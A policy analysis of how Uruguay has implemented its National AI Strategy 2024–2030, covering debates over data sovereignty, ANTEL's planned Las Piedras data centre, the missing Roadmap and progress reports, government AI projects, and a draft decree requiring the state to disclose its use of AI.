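One aim of the infrastructure line is to contribute to national sovereignty, but the Strategy doesn't define what that would mean for AI. It welcomes investment by Google and Microsoft and seeks access to foreign computing, while also promoting open-source alternatives. By 2026 AI sovereignty had become a subject of public debate, and Bartaburu (2026), in *IA soberana*, asked whether a country as small as Uruguay could become independent of the technology giants.

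ANTEL's president, Alejandro Paz, told Barrios (2026), in *Antel busca utilizar modelos abiertos de IA en su data center*, that AI tools currently run on servers outside Uruguay, so the data people enter can leave the country. He was most concerned about data on health, children and government, and about companies' strategic information. In response, ANTEL wants to run open models adapted to Uruguay at a new data centre in Las Piedras, north of Montevideo. Developers publish these models for others to download, so an organisation can use them without sending its data to the developer.

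ANTEL's vice-president, Pablo Álvarez, regards a state-owned telecommunications company as a strategic advantage, according to la diaria's *Antel reivindica su papel en la soberanía tecnológica de Uruguay* (2026). He also wants Uruguay to guarantee "minimum conditions of sovereignty" when data centres are built there, and to approach the question with its neighbours, according to la diaria's *Para el vicepresidente de Antel, hay que "pensar la soberanía* (2026). At ANTEL's conference in August 2026, the economist Cecilia Rikap likewise urged that digital sovereignty take priority, according to Náyade Ferreira's *Inteligencia Artificial: ¿Un negocio para todos o solo para los gigantes de la tecnología?* (2026).

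Others worry more about falling behind or driving investors away. Munyo (2026) argued in *El riesgo de frenar la IA* that the last thing Uruguay needs is new obstacles for people who decide to invest in it. Strict conditions on foreign data centres could be one such obstacle. Diego Aboal (2026) wrote in *Inteligencia Artificial: un país pequeño ante una oportunidad enorme* that AI might let the economy grow beyond what the country's size suggests, if Uruguay made an explicit, lasting decision to pursue this. A foreign service may well be the quickest way for a small firm to get a good tool.

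The cost and timing of ANTEL's project support some of this caution. TeleSemana's *Uruguay* (2026) gives the price as 70 million dollars, more than the 48 million the national research and innovation agency had for promoting innovation in 2023. The building will hold 330 racks, each with enough power for AI processors. Construction should start in July 2027 and the centre should open in the first half of 2029, leaving less than two years to use it before the Strategy's term ends.

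Even then, Uruguay would control where its data is processed but would still buy the chips abroad and probably rely on models trained by foreign companies. Paz accepts this and calls "absolute" technological sovereignty impossible. The state also still uses commercial clouds. Cardozo's *Uruguay apuesta a la inteligencia artificial para mejorar la eficiencia del Estado* describes government AI projects funded partly with cloud credits, which are prepaid computing time. Credits make a project cheap to start, but moving it to another supplier later can be expensive.

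The big technology companies also depend on the countries that host them. The Chilean expert Rodrigo del Río told Barrios (2026), in *La nube no flota*, that these companies need energy as well as good models, and that Uruguay can take advantage of the limits on their power. For instance, it could ask for computing time for its universities in return for a site and electricity, although a company that disliked the terms could choose another country.

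Da Rocha starts instead by asking which decisions Uruguay is unwilling to delegate to private suppliers. A data centre in Las Piedras wouldn't settle that question, because a ministry could keep every record inside the country and still rank benefit applicants with a formula bought from a foreign company.

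## What has been carried out since the Strategy was approved?

Uruguay's government promised in the Strategy to track the document's 70 actions through the Roadmap, six-monthly reports on a public monitoring tool and a mid-term review.

### The Roadmap and the progress reports

No published Roadmap had been found by December 2026, though one may exist. In November 2025, AGESIC's web page on AI and data linked to the Strategy, the Observatory, the Strategic Committee's minutes and the 2024 recommendations to parliament, but not to a Roadmap or a monitoring tool. AGESIC may have a working version that it shares only with other public bodies, but the monitoring was supposed to be public.

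Two other documents are easy to confuse with the Roadmap. One is a 2019 roadmap for data science and machine learning, which the industry ministry coordinated. The other is a 2024–2025 roadmap for ethical AI in Latin America and the Caribbean, which governments approved at a summit in Uruguay in 2024. Neither assigns the Strategy's actions to institutions.

Without a Roadmap, the progress reports have no clear starting point. The institutions leading each action must report on it, and the government was going to name them in the Roadmap. If the six-month reporting periods ran from the Strategy's approval, four rounds of reports would have been due by November 2026. The mid-term review is not late, since the midpoint of the Strategy's term is around the end of 2027.

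The OECD's database entry, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024–2030*, records that the Strategy has been evaluated but that the results are not public. Uruguay's contact point submitted the entry in July 2025 and an OECD analyst updated it in August, eight or nine months after the Strategy was approved. That was too early for a mid-term review, so the entry might refer to UNESCO's readiness assessment or to an internal check. It also names AGESIC as responsible for implementation, although AGESIC cannot retrain workers or rewrite copyright law by itself.

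### What the new government tracks instead

Orsi's government drew up 63 commitments from the programme of his coalition, the Frente Amplio. At the first cabinet meeting, in March 2025, Orsi gave each minister a folder of the commitments they were to lead. A monitoring agency in the Presidency tracks their progress, and the Presidencia de Uruguay's *Informe de Cumplimiento de los Compromisos de Gobierno* (2026) gives the results a year later.

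AI comes under the last commitment, number 63, on digital transformation. AGESIC leads it and plans ten projects that use AI and data to improve public management. The entry mentions neither the Strategy nor a Roadmap. Digital policy is not among the government's seven top priorities, which include education, health and child poverty. The new government had been in office for four months when Uruguay submitted the document to the OECD, so this doesn't mean that it has abandoned the Strategy.

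The entry has some of what a Roadmap would contain: a lead institution, a target of ten projects, a list of steps for 2026 and a budget. The government allocated an average of 7.5 million dollars a year, before tax. An Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) loan provides 4 million for goods and services and 1 million for staff, and general revenue provides another 2.5 million for staff. This budget also has to pay for cybersecurity, digital health records and the platform that connects public bodies' computer systems, and the entry doesn't give AI's share.

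The Presidency classes the commitment as being carried out with verifiable results. This status overstates progress on AI, because a commitment with several parts qualifies when at least one substantial part has produced results. The 2025 results were mostly improvements to online services. More than 20 were made simpler, including applications for passports and criminal-record certificates. The only result that concerns AI directly is a decree on testing innovative projects. Progress on the ten AI and data projects is promised for 2026.

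A new digital agenda, due for approval in 2026, could serve some of the Roadmap's purposes. The previous agenda, which ran to 2025, included a target for setting up institutions to govern AI and data. The March 2026 entry mentions no such institutions, so the target may well have been missed.

### What the rankings can show

There are no progress reports, and the two international rankings in the Strategy cannot measure its effects because they were already in the text that the committee approved in November 2024. They are a baseline, with Uruguay third in the Latin American AI Index, which Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence produces, and 19th in the world and second in South America in the Global Index on Responsible AI.

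Later editions will be hard to interpret too. The global index scores government frameworks, government actions and the work of companies, universities and civil-society groups, so publishing a strategy could improve a country's score for frameworks before anyone has acted on it. The Latin American index combines governance with research, adoption and basic conditions such as infrastructure, so a better score for laws could raise a country's overall score even if its companies made no progress. Rank also depends on other countries, and Uruguay could fall to fourth place without doing anything worse if Colombia improved quickly.

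The component scores are more useful than the overall rank. The score for AI adoption by companies, for example, measures something the Strategy set out to change. A rise in that score still wouldn't show that the Strategy caused the change, because businesses in other countries have also taken up AI since 2024.

### Projects and institutions

Several developments match actions in the Strategy. The last column of the table shows which began before the Strategy was approved and which came later. A match is only weak evidence that the Strategy influenced a development, because its actions are broad enough to cover most things a government might do with AI.

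| Development | Date | Closest action | Relation to the Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observatory and first survey of AI uses | 2024 | 1.1.c | Predates it |
| Algorithmic transparency guide | 2024 | 1.2.h | Predates it |
| AI training for public administration | Listed by the OECD | 2.4.f and 3.4.d | Fits it; starting date unclear |
| Decree on test environments | December 2025 | 1.2.l | Carries out a 2023 law |
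| Business council on AI ethics | May 2026 | 1.2.k | Fits it |
| National AI Centre | September 2026 | 3.2.a | Fits it and goes further |
| AI for Good Lab | Reported October 2026 | 3.4.a and 3.4.b | Fits it |
| Labour Ministry's review of employment rules | 2026 | 3.5.a | Fits it |
| Draft decree on AI in public administration | November 2026 | 1.1.b and 1.2.h | Fits it; no signature reported |

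The Observatory came out of Uruguay's open-government plan for 2021–2024. It opened with a guide to algorithmic transparency and the results of a first survey, *Relevamiento de casos de uso de aplicación de inteligencia artificial*, by AGESIC and UAIP, the authority for access to public information. The survey gathered cases that public bodies reported, so it could miss systems that a body overlooked or didn't think of as AI, and outsiders wouldn't notice the omission.

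The new government values the Observatory, which is listed first among the efforts to date in the Government of Uruguay's *Sexto Plan de Acción Nacional de Gobierno Abierto 2025–2029* (2025). But the Strategy planned a resource centre for all sectors, and keeping the Observatory open falls short of that. Repeating the survey would be a good next step because it would show which public bodies had started or stopped using AI since the first one.

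The OECD's *AI initiatives from Uruguay* lists AGESIC's courses for public officials separately from the Strategy. These courses cover part of the Strategy's training plan, which also includes training for judges, legislators and regulators.

Uruguay launched a business council on AI ethics with UNESCO's backing on 24 May 2026, according to *Uruguay a la vanguardia de una gobernanza ética de la IA*, an opinion column in the newspaper El País (Balsa, 2026). The council fits action 1.2.k, which encourages ethical principles in the private sector. It is also the closest thing so far to the ethical AI seal that businesses and the women's table had asked for. It is weaker than a seal because a hospital or bank can learn little from a company's membership about whether a particular product meets a standard.

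A National AI Centre was announced in September 2026, with a 10-million-dollar IDB loan to be spent over four and a half years. At about 2.2 million dollars a year, it is a serious project by Uruguayan standards. The centre is closer to what the universities proposed in 2023 than to the general encouragement in the Strategy. If spending starts at the end of 2026, the loan will last until 2031, after the Strategy has expired.

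The AI for Good Lab, which the government runs with Microsoft, is the clearest example of public offices adopting AI. Barrios (2026) reported on 6 October, in *Gobierno uruguayo desarrolla ocho proyectos de inteligencia artificial para mejorar procesos*, that the lab had finished three projects and had five under way. The eight projects include detecting pests, processing documents and handling applications to public bodies. Cardozo also describes work on tender documents at UTE, the state electricity company, and on applications at AGESIC itself. He presents all eight projects as deployed, which seems inconsistent with five still being in progress.

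Cardozo says the lab costs 400,000 dollars a year and works at a pace of 16 projects a year. If both figures are right, each project gets 25,000 dollars, perhaps plus cloud credits. That is half the sum Vacarezza called too small for a real project. It might be enough for a prototype that sorts documents, but a system that thousands of people depend on also needs maintenance, security checks and staff who understand it. The eight projects so far are half of one year's target. It is unclear whether they count towards the ten in the government's commitment. If they do, AGESIC could meet most of that commitment with small projects.

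The Labour Ministry's review of employment rules matches the part of action 3.5.a that calls for finding gaps in labour law. The ministry was missing from the Strategy's list of participants.

### Sandboxes, bills and the European treaty

The government issued the sandbox decree in December 2025, almost 22 months after parliament's deadline. It appears to be the one that the Presidencia de Uruguay lists as Decree 276/025, which sets out who creates and manages environments for innovative projects, especially those using data and AI. The government acted sooner on the cybersecurity articles of the same law. Maneiro's slides from 2025 link them to Decree 66 of that year, which has a lower number and so was issued earlier.

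The Presidency's report on the government's first year doesn't mention any trial under the new rules, but the rules were only three months old at the time. If the first company to run a trial needed no regulatory exceptions, the sandbox would have served mostly as free legal advice, which a start-up might still find useful.

Rules for private companies outside a sandbox mostly need a law. The Presidency's plans for 2026 included proposals to update the legislation on digital transformation, but didn't name a bill on AI. Orsi was more explicit in New York on 22 September 2026, when he said he wanted regulation that protects rights and raised the possibility of promoting Uruguay as a reliable regional hub for developing, testing and scaling AI, according to la diaria's *Orsi participó en evento sobre inteligencia artificial* (2026). The two aims can support each other, since a foreign hospital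 may prefer a product that has passed demanding tests, but they would conflict if investors asked for lighter rules in return for investing.

The Strategy also includes a promise to adhere more closely to international standards. The Council of Europe's AI convention is the obvious candidate because Uruguay observed the negotiations. The Presidency's entry on digital policy doesn't mention the convention, so it doesn't show whether Uruguay has signed it. Ratification would matter more than a signature because the treaty would bind Uruguay only after parliament approved it and the country ratified it.

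### The draft decree on AI in public administration

The most important regulatory step since the Strategy's approval, a decree on AI in public administration, was still a draft in late November 2026. On 24 November, Magni (2026) reported in *Orsi firmará decreto para regular uso de la inteligencia artificial* that the president would sign it. Under the draft, AGESIC would open specific channels for queries and complaints about the state's use of AI. The other main point is that the state will have to disclose when it uses AI, according to the headline of *El Estado deberá decir cuándo usa inteligencia artificial* in the magazine Caras y Caretas.

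The draft was probably further from signature than Magni's headline suggests. AGESIC held its annual event a day later, and la diaria's *Agesic prepara reglas para el uso de inteligencia artificial en el Estado* (2026) reported that the agency was still working on a proposal it planned to send to the executive. No official text or report of a signature had been found by 5 December, and the wording could still change.

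Requiring disclosure would make one of the Strategy's recommendations mandatory. Today, the family whose benefit application the ministry's system puts in the slow queue might never learn that software sorted it. If they knew, they could ask about the criteria and consider a challenge under Article 16 of the data protection law. The decree could not remove that article's "only basis" condition, because only parliament can amend a statute.

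How useful a notice is depends largely on when and how it reaches people. A sentence on the ministry's website could satisfy a loosely worded duty, but few applicants would read it. A notice attached to each decision would be far more useful. The government also has to decide which uses of AI require a notice. If officials had to disclose every letter drafted with a chatbot, people would see so many notices that they would soon ignore them. But a duty limited to final decisions could miss systems that set the order in which officials read applications.

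The complaints channel would give people a place to raise problems, which action 1.1.b also calls for. AGESIC could pass on the family's complaint or recommend a correction, but under Article 74 of Law 20.212 it has no power to overturn the ministry's refusal. Sending parliament a list of unresolved complaints, as AGESIC already does for cybersecurity, would put some pressure on ministries.

The channel would also test AGESIC's independence. One of the AI for Good Lab's projects processes applications at the agency, so anyone complaining about that system would be complaining to the organisation that runs it. According to la diaria, the agency is also testing access to public services through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. If AI answers some of those messages, AGESIC will be among the first bodies that have to tell people they are dealing with AI.

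It is also unclear which bodies the decree would bind. A president can instruct ministries, but the constitution gives autonomy to Uruguay's state companies, the social security bank BPS and the departmental governments, and decrees often only encourage them to comply. The state electricity company UTE already has an AI project and BPS pays family allowances, so a decree limited to ministries would leave out some of the offices where AI affects people most. The decree would not cover private companies.

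A decree needs neither a new law nor the national consensus that the Strategy sought for wider rules. This makes it quicker to adopt, but a later president could repeal it just as easily.
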